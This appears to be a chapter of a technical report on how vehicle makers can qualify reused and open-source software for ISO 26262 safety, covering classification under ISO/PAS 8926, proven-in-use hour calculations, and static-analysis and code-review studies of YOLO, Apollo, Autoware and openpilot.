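Clause 12 of part 8 is the standard's original procedure for reusing software. It requires engineers to specify what the component must do, how it is configured and how it behaves when something goes wrong. Tests must cover those requirements in normal and failure conditions, and the component must have no known error that could violate a safety requirement. At ASIL D, engineers also measure how much of the code the tests execute. The result is valid only if the component is unchanged.

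Much of this is practical for the resizing library, because a resizing function has a correct answer. The maker could require the library to resize each frame in less than 5 milliseconds, with every output pixel within one brightness step of a reference calculation. It could then test thousands of frames automatically.

Clause 12 also requires evidence that the developers followed a recognised national or international standard, but the volunteers who wrote the library followed none. Ahmann recommends the clause only for less complex software. A resizing function usually gives the same output for the same input, but an operating system's behaviour also depends on what it has done since it started. Tests of its interface therefore cover a much smaller share of what it can do.

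### How ISO/PAS 8926 classifies software

ISO approved ISO/PAS 8926 to bring complex pre-existing software into the ISO 26262 framework, according to the ELISA Project's *ISO-PAS 8926 Overview and ISO 26262 3rd ed. Activity Planning* (2023). ELISA is a Linux Foundation project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

The procedure starts by classifying the element by uncertainty about how it was developed, which may make systematic faults more likely, and by its complexity, which may make those faults harder to find. A low level of one partly compensates for a high level of the other. An engineer can read and test a 50-line function thoroughly without knowing who wrote it, and can place some trust in a large program if its developers kept good records. If a large program has no records, the engineer has neither basis for confidence.

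The classification determines whether clause 12 is enough. If it isn't, the element needs further work. For ISO's Class II elements, this includes evaluating whether the element is suitable and doing extra verification of its use. ISO also lets an organisation set an upper limit on complexity, above which the extra work would be unmanageable. It recommends against using elements that exceed this limit.

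Elements of every class need an impact analysis. For the resizing library, the maker would check that the vehicle's computer has enough memory and processor time, and that the library's interface fits the surrounding software. The library can probably draw text and save files, which the vehicle doesn't need. The maker has to show that such unused functions can't interfere with safety, or leave them out when compiling the library. The maker must also show that unintended behaviour is absent or carries a sufficiently low risk. Absence is very hard to prove, so most arguments will have to rely on low risk.

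### Classifying the image library

Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project that develops basic software for vehicle computers, has turned these criteria into a checklist. An early version of its *Component Classification Guideline*, from April 2025, rates the uncertainty of the development process (P) and the complexity (C) from 1 (best) to 3. The table applies the guideline's six process measures to an invented library, libresize.

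| Process measure | What libresize has | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Development rules | Coding rules that nothing enforces | Partial |
| Requirements | A manual that describes the main functions | Partial |
| Description of functions and properties | Documentation for every public function | High |
| Design specification | Nothing | None |
| Configuration | A full list of build options | High |
| Tests | Automatic tests, a few of which fail on Arm chips | Partial |

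P is 1 only if the evidence rates high on every measure. P is 2 if there are gaps but their risk is low enough or the maker can reduce it, and 3 otherwise. In this example, the maker plans to write a design specification from the source code and fix the failing tests, so P is 2.

The complexity measures have numerical limits.

| Complexity measure | Not high | High but manageable | High and not manageable | libresize |
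|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, without comments | Under 1,000 | About 1,000 | Over 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Test coverage | Over 90% | Over 60% | No tests | 72% |
| Public functions | Under 5 | About 5 | Over 5 | 40 |
| Function parameters | Under 5 | About 5 | Over 5 | Up to 8 |

The guideline also sets a limit of about ten lines of "unsafe" code, in which Rust switches off some memory checks. All these limits are for Rust, and the guideline's entry for C++ reads only "TODO". Libresize is in C++, where the compiler makes no such checks anywhere, so the unsafe-code measure doesn't transfer. Libresize has manageable test coverage but exceeds the upper limits for lines of code, public functions and parameters, so C = 3.

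A component with P = 1 and C = 1 is qualifiable under clause 12, and one with P = 3 and C = 3 is unusable for safety purposes. A component with P = 2 and C = 3 is rated "QR", meaning it may be qualifiable with additional effort.

The process rating matters more here than the line count. With P = 2, the result would still be QR if an assessor rated the complexity as manageable (C = 2). But if the assessor didn't believe the maker could fill the gaps in the process evidence, P would be 3, and the maker would have to find another library or write one. Whether the gaps can be filled is a matter of judgement, and the guideline sets no numerical limit for it.

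A completed draft of Eclipse S-CORE's *Component Classification* shows how much judgement is involved. It covers LoLa, a C++ program that carries messages between other programs. A carmaker had already qualified LoLa as part of its own platform, but not all of the supporting documents are public, so P = 2. The draft rates the number of lines of code as "high but manageable" but leaves the number blank. With C = 2, LoLa is also classified as QR.

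Eclipse S-CORE's current procedure no longer includes the numerical limits. A later version of the project's *Component Classification Guideline* lists the parts of ISO/PAS 8926 that it is meant to satisfy and refers to a template for the details. That template, *Component Classification*, keeps the steps and possible outcomes but has no limits for lines, functions or parameters. The *Component Classification Template* had the status "valid" in May 2026.

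For a QR component, the guideline recommends filling gaps in its documents until the ratings improve. If a component has too many lines or functions, engineers work out its internal structure from the source code and classify each part, dividing parts further until they are simple enough. They then qualify the parts. The guideline describes this last step for ASIL B, so a maker with an ASIL D requirement should expect more work.

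### Whether a limit of 1,000 lines suits perception software

Hardly any established image or neural-network library would meet these limits. OpenCV's resizing function has six parameters, which is enough to put it in the "not manageable" category, and PyTorch's standard two-dimensional convolution has seven. Their developers could meet the limit by packing the parameters into one object, but the functions would be no easier to understand.

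Line counts also don't capture what makes this code difficult. A 200-line GPU program may run thousands of calculations at once and contain timing faults that rarely appear, while a 3,000-line library may be mostly the same simple loop repeated for different pixel formats. S-CORE chose the 1,000-line limit itself, whereas ISO defines complexity as how difficult software is to understand and verify, and allows qualitative measures as well as line counts.

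Dividing a library into small parts can hide faults between them. Suppose the vehicle uses 300 lines of libresize that calculate pixel positions and 700 that blend the pixels. Both parts are within the limit, and both may pass their own tests. But if one measures positions from the corner of a pixel and the other from its centre, the complete function shifts every image. The maker therefore has to test the whole function as well.

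Strict limits are still useful. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026) cites an assessment that found significant gaps between Baidu's Apollo and the software guidelines in ISO 26262, especially in modules that rely on GPU deep-learning libraries. Those libraries are hard to verify, and a generous limit would conceal this. The limits work better as a signal that a component needs closer study than as a test it must pass.

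### Buying a component developed for an assumed use

A maker can avoid some of this work by buying a *safety element out of context* (SEooC), a component that a supplier develops to ISO 26262 without knowing which vehicle will use it. The supplier assumes safety requirements and operating conditions, develops the component for them, and lists the conditions as *assumptions of use*. An operating system supplier might assume, for example, that the computer has error-correcting memory and a separate chip that restarts it if it freezes.

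The maker then has to check every assumption. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, written for users of its chips, makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of them. Some assumptions are easy to overlook. Ahmann points out that ARM Trusted Firmware, low-level software on many processors, can stop cores for security reasons. If an operating system's developers assumed that its cores would keep running, it could then miss a deadline even without a fault in the operating system itself.

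This route suits operating systems because many products need the same services. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) lists LynxSecure, a commercial product for running several systems on one computer, as certified to ASIL D. The makers of L4Re, a similar open-source product, expected ASIL D certification in the last quarter of 2026. The source code of such products is often public, but according to Ahmann, their safety documents are often available only to paying customers or members.

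A certificate needs careful reading. Ahmann's example is the Qt Safe Renderer, which draws warning symbols on a vehicle's display. Its certificate refers to the software-development part of ISO 26262, up to ASIL D, but for other standards it refers to tool qualification. Ahmann considers that procedure questionable for software that runs in the finished product.

The maker can't use this route for libresize, because its developers didn't work to ISO 26262. The maker would have to replace it with a certified library. S-CORE isn't a certified product either. Eclipse S-CORE (2026) describes it as a foundation for commercial products and leaves responsibility for ISO 26262 compliance with the project that builds the production vehicle.

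### Assembling the evidence afterwards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 developed from it. Its Route 3S allows engineers to assess software whose developers didn't follow the standard. The engineers write the missing safety requirements as precisely as they would for new software, document the design, and show that people have reviewed and tested the code systematically. They also identify the credible ways the software could fail and explain how the system deals with each.

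The developers of Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices, are using Route 3S to seek certification for a subset of its code. Choosing a subset keeps the work manageable. The maker could do the same with the few libresize functions that the vehicle needs.

The route depends on access to the design. An engineer can reconstruct libresize's design from its source code, but the camera driver is a compiled file from a supplier that no longer exists. Recovering a design from machine instructions is slow and uncertain, and nobody is left to confirm the result. A vehicle maker also cannot use an IEC 61508 certificate alone to prove compliance with ISO 26262. IEC 61508 grades software by *safety integrity levels* (SILs) from 1 to 4, which have no official conversion to ASILs.

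### Moving the safety requirement elsewhere

The maker can try to make the vehicle safe even if the camera driver fails, instead of showing that the driver itself is safe. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, a method called *decomposition*. If one element is developed only to QM, the other must meet the requirement at its original level.

If the example vehicle had a separate radar that could trigger braking without the camera, that might be enough for cars. Pedestrians reflect radar much more weakly, so the maker would need strong evidence that the radar was enough for them too. The radar could not read stop signs, so the camera driver and resizing library would keep their safety requirement for those.

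A common arrangement uses a *challenge-response watchdog*, a small separate chip that sends the main computer a question at regular intervals and forces a safe state if the right answer doesn't arrive in time. The watchdog can detect a frozen operating system, but it can miss an old or distorted camera frame because the computer processing that frame can still answer every question correctly. *Code, Compliance, and Confusion* (Ahmann, 2026) advises checking where the safety requirement really lies and proving that the watchdog works.

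ISO/PAS 8926 treats software as safety-related if its errors could violate a safety requirement, so the maker can't just label a component QM. Leaving a component at QM also requires evidence that it can't interfere with the element now responsible for the safety requirement, for example by overwriting its memory.

### How many hours "proven in use" requires

The camera driver has delivered ten million test frames without an error. Clause 14 of part 8 allows a maker to rely on such a record, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that the clause can cover COTS components not designed for cars. The record must show that the rate of relevant incidents is below a limit that depends on the ASIL.

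The necessary number of hours follows from a short calculation. Suppose incidents happen at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below a limit λ, the maker needs enough hours that a component exactly at the limit would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record:

e^(−λ*T*) = 1 − *C*, so *T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

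For ASIL D, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 sets the limit at one incident per billion hours, with 70% confidence. Since −ln(0.3) is about 1.2, the maker needs about 1.2 billion hours without an incident to meet it. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 30 million hours a year and take 40 years to reach that total.

| Level | Limit per hour | Hours at 70% confidence | Years for the fleet | Hours at 95% confidence | Years for the fleet |
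|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 40 | 3 billion | 100 |
| ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 4 | 300 million | 10 |
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 0.4 | 30 million | 1 |

Published summaries give different limits for the lower ASILs. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* agrees on ASIL C and D but gives limits ten times looser for A and B, so a maker should use the table in the standard itself. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* applies the same formula to SIL 2 under IEC 61508, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and obtains 30 million hours at 95% confidence and 46 million at 99%.

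Seventy per cent confidence is modest, since a component exactly at the limit would have a 30% chance of passing. A single recorded incident roughly doubles the ASIL D requirement to 2.4 billion hours, which would take the fleet 81 years.

At 30 frames per second, the camera driver's ten million frames amount to 93 hours. This is useful test evidence, but far less than the route requires even at ASIL A. Without source code, a specification or a supplier, the driver also fails almost every other route. The maker will probably have to replace it, or redesign the vehicle so that safety doesn't depend on it.

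### When past use is valid evidence

Software failures can be treated as random even though software does the same thing whenever the same conditions recur. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, explain that the randomness comes from outside the software, because traffic, weather and timing trigger faults unpredictably. If the software has only rare, independent faults, their combined failures closely follow the constant-rate model.

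Past use is good evidence only if it included the conditions that matter. Suppose a device driver counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which overflows after 49.7 days. If every vehicle restarts daily, the fleet could drive for a billion hours without triggering the fault, even though it would occur in any vehicle left on for 50 days.

Schäbe and Braband illustrate the problem with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers reused a guidance component and its software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, and reduced testing because of that record. Ariane 5 had a greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a number too large for the software to convert. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the flight failed. Schäbe and Braband estimate that even all 116 Ariane 4 missions would have supplied only about 116 hours of evidence, and those hours were a poor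 guide to how the component would behave on Ariane 5's different flight path.

Their other example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that by the day before the first accident, the machines had about 50,000 hours of apparently flawless use. Even SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508, would have required 300,000 hours, though a hospital might have been impressed by 50,000. One fault occurred only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. In the other, a counter occasionally overflowed to zero, causing the software to skip its safety checks.

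Schäbe and Braband conclude that a valid record of past use needs similar components in similar environments. The people keeping it must be able to observe and record every failure, and must also record the hours of use and when a unit is out of service. They add that a component with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) also interprets the standards strictly, requiring both the compiled software and the processor to be identical.

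These conditions make the route much harder for open-source software than it would seem from the operating hours alone. A million private cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate 1.2 billion hours in three years. But they would all have to keep the same version of the resizing library throughout, even if its developers fixed a serious bug in the first month.

### Whether wide use counts as evidence

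Supporters of open-source software reasonably argue that popular components deserve some trust. A widely used image library runs on many processors and is built with many compilers, so its users are likely to find a crash in a common function quickly. A new library written by the vehicle maker could follow ISO 26262 closely and still contain faults that users of the older library reported years ago.

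Ahmann, who works on bringing open-source software into safety-critical products, nevertheless calls proven in use a "very questionable" route for such software. People often cite Linux's use in driver-assistance systems, but Ahmann replies that these systems are highly customised and that Linux installations differ in version, settings, drivers and hardware. Popularity isn't enough because the standard requires evidence about the same item in a comparable safety context.

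Users are also much more likely to report software crashes than silent faults, such as a resizing library shifting every image by one pixel. If such a fault caused a vehicle's detector to miss a pedestrian, the miss would probably be recorded as the detector's error and would not appear in the library's record. A record of use is therefore least likely to contain the faults that are most likely to reach a model unnoticed.

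Even a careful log can mislead if it lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when a planned manoeuvre is safe or by allowing a dangerous one. They show that if the log counts failures without recording which kind each was, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

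Recording the kind of failure takes work because, when the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends partly on the simulation's assumptions.

Wide use is therefore good supporting evidence, particularly for choosing between two libraries, but it isn't enough on its own to support an argument at ASIL D. A maker can use it better by searching a library's public bug reports for faults that affect the functions the vehicle uses, and testing for them.

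### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is broader than ISO 26262. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and has a separate section on tools, COTS products and legacy components. The maker has to identify these and argue that it has adequately reduced the risks they bring. UL 4600 leaves the choice of method largely open, so the maker could support the argument with evidence from any of the six routes. The standard also makes it harder to leave a supporting component out of the safety case by simply assuming it is safe.

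ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and extends ISO 26262 to trained models. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the AI system as a whole and its models come under ISO/PAS 8800, but a pre-processing component that doesn't use AI comes under ISO 26262, even when it is part of the AI system. The resizing library therefore still needs one of the six routes, even though it serves a neural network.

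ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, which applies to PyTorch when engineers use it for training. The division helps with planning, but it can separate two teams that need to talk to each other. The team that qualifies the library may accept a change of one brightness step in a pixel, but only the team responsible for the detector can find out whether the detector tolerates that change.

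### The third edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force in December 2026, but its replacement is well advanced. Part 8, which contains clauses 12 and 14, became a Draft International Standard this autumn. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on 14 October, so national standards bodies can vote and comment until early January 2027. Other parts may be further behind, as ISO still listed part 7, on production and operation, as a working draft in June.

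The draft of part 8 keeps both the qualification of software components and the proven-in-use argument. Ahmann describes ISO/PAS 8926 as an interim specification that will become part of the third edition, although the draft's published scope doesn't mention pre-existing software by name. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL Solutions predicted that the new edition would adapt the software requirements in part 6 to machine learning and align with ISO/PAS 8800. It expected publication no earlier than 2027, which still looks realistic.

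The draft exempts systems that are in production or under development when the new edition comes out. A maker developing the example vehicle now can therefore continue with the 2018 edition and ISO/PAS 8926. Keeping the classification and the reasons for it in a form that can be revised would be sensible, because the next model may have to meet different criteria.

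## Checking the source code

Most of the routes to acceptance require evidence that few dangerous faults remain in a component. If the maker has the source code, as it does for the resizing library, it can look for faults directly. A person can read a few hundred lines carefully, but for a library of 12,000 lines engineers rely heavily on static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. ISO 26262 calls for static analysis alongside coding guidelines and systematic testing. A clean result is stronger evidence from some tools than from others.

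### How static analysis tools differ

Suppose the resizing library shrinks each row of a frame to 640 pixels with the line `row[x] = frame[3*x + 1]`. *x* runs from 0 to 639, so the last position the program reads is 3 × 639 + 1 = 1918. A row of 1920 pixels has positions 0 to 1919, so the read stays within the row. But a row of 1918 pixels ends at position 1917, so the program would read one value past the end.

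A *pattern matcher* searches for constructs that often cause trouble, such as C functions that copy text without checking its length. It would report nothing here, because the line contains no suspicious function. A *bug finder* follows values through the program. If another part passes in a row of 1918 pixels, it can trace that width to this line and report the error, but it may miss the error if the width comes from a configuration file.

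A *sound* analyser checks every possible run of the program for certain classes of error, usually by calculating with ranges instead of single values. If the width can be anything from 1 to 4096, the analyser finds that position 1918 may not exist and raises an alarm. If the engineer specifies that the camera always delivers 1920 pixels, the analyser proves the line safe, but the proof holds only if the engineer is right about the camera.

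Sound analysers achieve this coverage but raise false alarms. Suppose the library instead makes each output row a third as wide as the input row, rounded down. The last position it reads is then always inside the row. But an analyser that tracks each range separately records only that the width is between 3 and 4096 and the position between 1 and 4093. It can't rule out position 4093 in a row of 3 pixels, so it raises an alarm about correct code. More precise analysers also track how the two numbers are related, which takes more time and memory.

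*Automatic Sound Static Analysis for Integration Verification of AUTOSAR Software* (Kaestner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2023) describes using a sound analyser on industrial projects built on AUTOSAR, a standard architecture for vehicle software. Kaestner and colleagues reduced false alarms by adjusting the precision of the analysis to each program. They work for the company that sells the tool, so a vehicle maker should try the tool on its own code before relying on their experience.

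| Method | Examples | What it means if the tool reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Flawfinder, Bandit, simple Semgrep rules | The code contains none of the listed patterns |
| Bug finding | Polyspace Bug Finder, CodeQL | The tool found no likely defect of certain kinds, but some may remain |
| Sound analysis | Astrée, Polyspace Code Prover | Certain errors can't occur if the stated assumptions hold |

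These tools mostly look for code that could crash, corrupt memory or let an attacker in. A function that swaps red and blue does none of these things, so even a sound analyser would accept it unless someone had specified the correct colour order in a form the tool could check. Many preprocessing faults that lower a detector's accuracy are of this kind.

### The TIGARS study of YOLO

For TIGARS, Bloomfield and colleagues ran Polyspace Bug Finder on YOLO's C and C++ code. They chose YOLO because its code is public and two project partners had used it in an early speed-control prototype for a golf buggy. They analysed the detection program and its libraries for training, image handling and matrix arithmetic, along with third-party code for Nvidia GPUs and webcams.

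| Type of check | What the tool found | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time errors | Unsafe handling of files and buffers | Something could overwrite memory or replace system files |
| Run-time errors | Memory and files that the program never releases | Crashes, corrupted data |
| Run-time errors | Many unchecked calls to `free()` | Wrong but plausible weights |
| Run-time errors | Possible divisions by zero in the training code | A crash, if the system trains while in use |
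| MISRA coding rules | Violations of two mandatory rules | A crash, a failure to start, or memory leaks |
| Concurrency | Two activities that can use one image buffer at the same time | A corrupted display, or missed and false detections |

MISRA C is a set of rules for writing C in critical systems. The two rules that YOLO broke, 21.17 and 21.18, concern standard functions for handling text and blocks of memory. A program must not make these functions run past the end of a buffer or give them an unsuitable length. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a damaged configuration file could cause such an overrun.

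The concurrency conflict was in a demonstration program that displays a webcam stream while the detector processes it. If the conflict corrupted only the display, a human operator might lose confidence and take over. If it corrupted the detector's input, the detector could miss objects or report ones that weren't there. Bloomfield and colleagues consider corrupted input potentially more serious, though it may be dangerous only if the same failure reaches the decision component several times.

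The `free()` finding is the most relevant to trained models. A C program reserves a block of memory and calls `free()` to give it back. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that invalid calls could lead to incorrect weights in the network, but don't explain how. For example, the program might free the block that holds one layer's weights while the network is still using them. It may then get the same block the next time it requests memory. If it loads another layer's weights into that block, both layers will use the new weights.

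Each of those numbers is a reasonable weight, so a range check would pass. The weights file would still have the right hash. The detector would run at normal speed but output the wrong bounding boxes.

But an unchecked call isn't necessarily a fault. C allows a program to call `free()` on a null pointer, and the surrounding code may make an invalid call impossible. The team planned to walk through the code next to identify which important functions the defects affected. It didn't trigger any of the defects, measure any change in YOLO's detections, or give counts. The study is good evidence that established tools work on this kind of code and find things worth fixing, but it doesn't show that the defects change what a model detects, which the first TIGARS claim requires.

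### Scans of Apollo, Autoware and openpilot

Haque and colleagues scanned the open-source driving systems Apollo, Autoware, and openpilot. Openpilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed while a human supervises. They used Flawfinder for C and C++, Bandit for Python, and Semgrep for all three languages. Semgrep also checked third-party packages against lists of known vulnerabilities.

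| Project | Flawfinder findings | Bandit findings | Semgrep findings in the project's code | Semgrep findings in third-party packages | Third-party packages scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 604 in 1,957 files | 121 in 314 files | 71 | 91 | 1,515 |
| openpilot | 310 in 432 files | 1,179 in 481 files | 57 | 1 | 314 |
| Autoware Core | 26 in 605 files | 9 in 25 files | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Haque and colleagues' results don't safely support the conclusion that openpilot has terrible Python code or that Autoware is nearly perfect. They list 1,179 "vulnerable files" for openpilot, although they analysed only 481 Python files. They give the same number for total weaknesses, and the two columns also match for the other projects' Python code, so the "vulnerable files" column almost certainly counts findings rather than files.

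Most of openpilot's Python findings concern the handling of exceptional conditions. This Bandit category includes both code that silently discards errors, which can be dangerous, and ordinary `assert` statements, which are common in tests. A thoroughly tested project can therefore get a worse score than an untested one. The published totals don't separate discarded errors from `assert` statements.

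The Autoware scan covered only the core packages, but much of the perception code is in a separate repository called Universe. Semgrep scanned none of Autoware's third-party packages, so it could not have found any vulnerable ones. Haque and colleagues suggest that the lack of findings may be due to a small codebase or up-to-date packages, but it seems more likely that the tools couldn't read the files in which ROS 2 projects list their dependencies.

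Apollo's 91 third-party findings are better supported, because a second pair of tools found known vulnerabilities in 84 of 1,532 components, close to Semgrep's result. Semgrep rated 15 of its findings critical and 37 high. But Haque and colleagues name only JavaScript packages, such as ejs, json5 and tar-fs. These probably belong to Apollo's browser-based control screen or the tools that build it, not to the software between the camera and the brakes. An attacker might still get in through them, but a maker worried about wrong detections would do better to start elsewhere.

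Flawfinder's counts need the most caution because it looks mainly for the names of risky functions. It may flag a line that copies 5,760 bytes into a buffer even if the buffer is large enough. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that all their tools can give false positives and miss real faults. They don't report how many findings they confirmed by hand.

### An overflow that Autoware fixed

*Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied CodeQL to several versions of Autoware, Apollo and the simulator AirSim. CodeQL first builds a database of the program's structure, which for C++ requires monitoring compilation. An engineer then queries the database, for example to find every route by which an external number can reach a memory allocation without a check. Rebuilding old versions took a lot of effort because some required libraries were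 no longer available.

Integer overflow made up 59.6% of the findings and poor input validation 16.1%. Findings were most common in code that handles sensor data, especially from lidar, and often persisted for more than six months. Apollo's main modules had about 131 findings per version. Flawfinder reported 604 for Apollo, many of them related to buffer handling. The two studies covered different versions and files, but such a large difference suggests that the number of findings depends at least as much on the tool as on the code.

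Cheng and colleagues sent two bug reports to Autoware and four to Apollo, and Autoware's developers fixed both of their bugs within a month. The defective code was meant to keep a region of interest inside the image. It added the region's left edge to its width and trimmed the region if the sum exceeded the image width. If a corrupted message contains a left edge of 4,294,967,000 and a width of 640, the sum wraps around to 344 in 32-bit arithmetic. Since 344 is less than the image width of 1920, the code does not trim the region, and a later step may read far outside the image.

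This defect is real and easy to repair, but a normal camera message would never contain such a number. Cheng and colleagues describe a direct link between the severity of the vulnerabilities and the performance of the driving system, based on how the developers responded. That response shows that the developers took the reports seriously, but the study did not measure the effect on driving because it did not run a vehicle or a simulation with and without the defects.

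### Coding rules and GPU code

Tabani (2019), in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, compared Apollo with the standard's guidelines on software design, implementation and testing. The assessment found significant gaps, particularly in modules that use GPU libraries. Developers wrote much of this software for the general market rather than for cars.

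Some of the conflict with GPU code comes from how GPUs work. ISO 26262 recommends restricting pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and avoiding reserving memory while a program runs. A program for an Nvidia GPU normally reserves memory on the GPU and passes its address to the kernels. Developers can reduce the risk by reserving all the memory at start-up, but they can't easily do without pointers. An assessor therefore has to separate rule violations caused by careless programming from those that are unavoidable. Apollo has also had several major releases since 2019, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

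In *From Leaderboard to Deployment*, Kochanthara and colleagues derived safety requirements for Apollo's perception system from ISO 26262 and from ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough. Checking the system against such requirements can expose a missing safety mechanism, which no coding rule would reveal.

Companies often use research code as a starting point. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* ran Bandit and Pylint, a Python checker, on 178 research repositories of 3D object detectors. Only 13 (7.3%) had no critical errors and no high-severity security issues. Pylint also reports an error when a required library isn't installed on the machine running the check, so some of the other 165 may work properly.

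In 69 of the repositories, the code caught errors and silently ignored them. In one example, a program tries to load trained weights and carries on if loading fails. The network would then run with whatever weights it already had, possibly random ones, without warning the engineer. A repository's number of GitHub stars did not correlate significantly with its number of errors. This weakens the argument that popular components deserve trust, at least for research code.

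### The security review of YOLOv7

People can find faults that a scan misses. For *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (2023), Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues at the security company Trail of Bits spent about four engineer-weeks reviewing a later version of YOLO, written in Python. One of them, Heidy Khlaaf, had also worked on the TIGARS study. They first listed ways to attack the system, then examined the most exposed code by hand and with CodeQL and Semgrep.

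Reviewers of YOLOv7's source code reported 12 problems, five of high severity. For example, YOLOv7 reads a network's structure from a configuration file and runs parts of it as Python code. Developers often download these files, so an attacker who altered one could run commands on the training machine. The project also had no automated tests.

Developers can prepare a PyTorch model for deployment by *tracing* it, which means running it once on a sample input and recording the operations. If the program branches depending on the input, tracing records only the branch that the sample took, and the deployed model then takes that branch every time. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) reports that the reviewers generated an input for which the traced and original models gave different outputs.

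This supports the first TIGARS claim more directly than the Polyspace study does, because the weights were the same and only the supporting code differed. The public summary doesn't say how large the difference was or whether an ordinary street scene would cause it.

Crighton and colleagues concluded that YOLOv7 was unsuitable for security-critical applications such as autonomous vehicles. Trail of Bits adds that YOLOv7 is an academic prototype that its developers never meant for production. The developers did not reply to the reviewers. The reviewers also lacked time to compare the network code with the papers that specify it, so they did not establish whether YOLOv7 calculates what its designers intended.

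### Analysing Python

Python is harder to analyse than C because it is *dynamically typed*, which means a variable can hold a number at one moment and a list or an image the next. In the expression `a + b`, for example, `a` and `b` could each hold any of these.

| Contents of `a` and `b` | Result of `a + b` |
|---|---|
| The Python integers 200 and 100 | 300 |
| The lists [200] and [100] | The list [200, 100] |
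| 8-bit NumPy arrays that contain 200 and 100 | An array that contains 44 |

C types are set at compile time, so an analysis tool can use them. A tool analyzing Python code often has to rely on assumed types, or allow for every possible type and raise many alarms.

Python's design prevents overflow and underflow in its own integers, which grow as needed, but not in the NumPy arrays that image code mostly uses. The last row is therefore also a correction to the TIGARS report, where Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that Python's design prevents both.

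They also doubted in 2020 that ML developers would keep to a subset of the language that is easier to analyse. The shortage of Python tools they reported has since eased. CodeQL and Semgrep can follow data through Python programs, as the YOLOv7 review shows. Many projects now add type hints, and checkers such as mypy and Pyright can find violations. A hint can specify that an array contains 32-bit floating-point numbers, but normally not that they range from 0 to 1 rather than 0 to 255, so type checking would still miss the normalisation fault.

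Researchers have also built stronger tools. Mopsa performs sound analysis on part of Python and can include the C code that a program calls. Nagini proves properties of Python programs if developers add types and formal specifications. Neither can verify a framework the size of PyTorch. For most makers, it is more practical to keep Python out of the vehicle by running the converted network from C++ code, and to check the Python code that remains in training with known-answer tests.

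### Rewriting a component

The TIGARS advice to consider rewriting code that tools can't verify is practical for the thousand or so lines of libresize that the example vehicle uses. In Rust, ordinary code can't read past the end of an array, because the program checks each position and stops if it is out of range. A sudden stop is easier for a safety monitor to notice than a wrong pixel. Rust doesn't prevent every related fault, since integers wrap around in release builds unless developers switch on a check.

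Tools for SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada, can prove before the program runs that no array access or calculation will go out of range. For the proof to work, developers usually have to state what each function requires, such as a minimum image width, and what it guarantees.

A maker can also rework existing code without changing its language. *How Apex.AI Certified ROS 2 According to ISO 26262 ASIL D* (2021) describes how the software company did this with open-source ROS 2 packages. Apex.AI reduced the features in each package, made it use a fixed amount of memory, and removed recursion (functions that call themselves) and calls that can wait indefinitely. Static analysis was one of many steps, which also included writing requirements, testing and compiling a safety manual. The account comes from the vendor, but it gives a realistic idea of how much work it takes to turn popular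 open-source code into a certified product.

Any rewrite may introduce new faults, so the maker should run both versions on millions of recorded frames and investigate every difference. If the new version rounds pixels differently, someone also has to check that the detector performs as well as before.

### Proving that code is correct

A *machine-checked proof* can show that a program computes the right result, as well as that it doesn't crash. Developers state what the program must do as a mathematical theorem, write a proof that the code does it, and have a small, trusted program check every step of the proof. For the resizing library, the theorem could be that every output pixel is within one brightness step of the correct weighted average. That would rule out the half-pixel shifts and rounding faults that ordinary static analysis misses.

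The obstacle to formally verifying source code used to be the labor required. In the best-known example, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed its main proof in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work on fewer than 10,000 lines of C. Cryptographic libraries were verified next, because their functions are short and have exact definitions. In 2025 Python's developers finished replacing its built-in hash functions with verified code from the research project HACL*. A vehicle maker might use such functions to check a weights file.

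With AI systems, these proofs take much less work. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who helps develop the proof language Lean, used Anthropic's Claude to write a Lean version of zlib, a compression library used in a vast number of products. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

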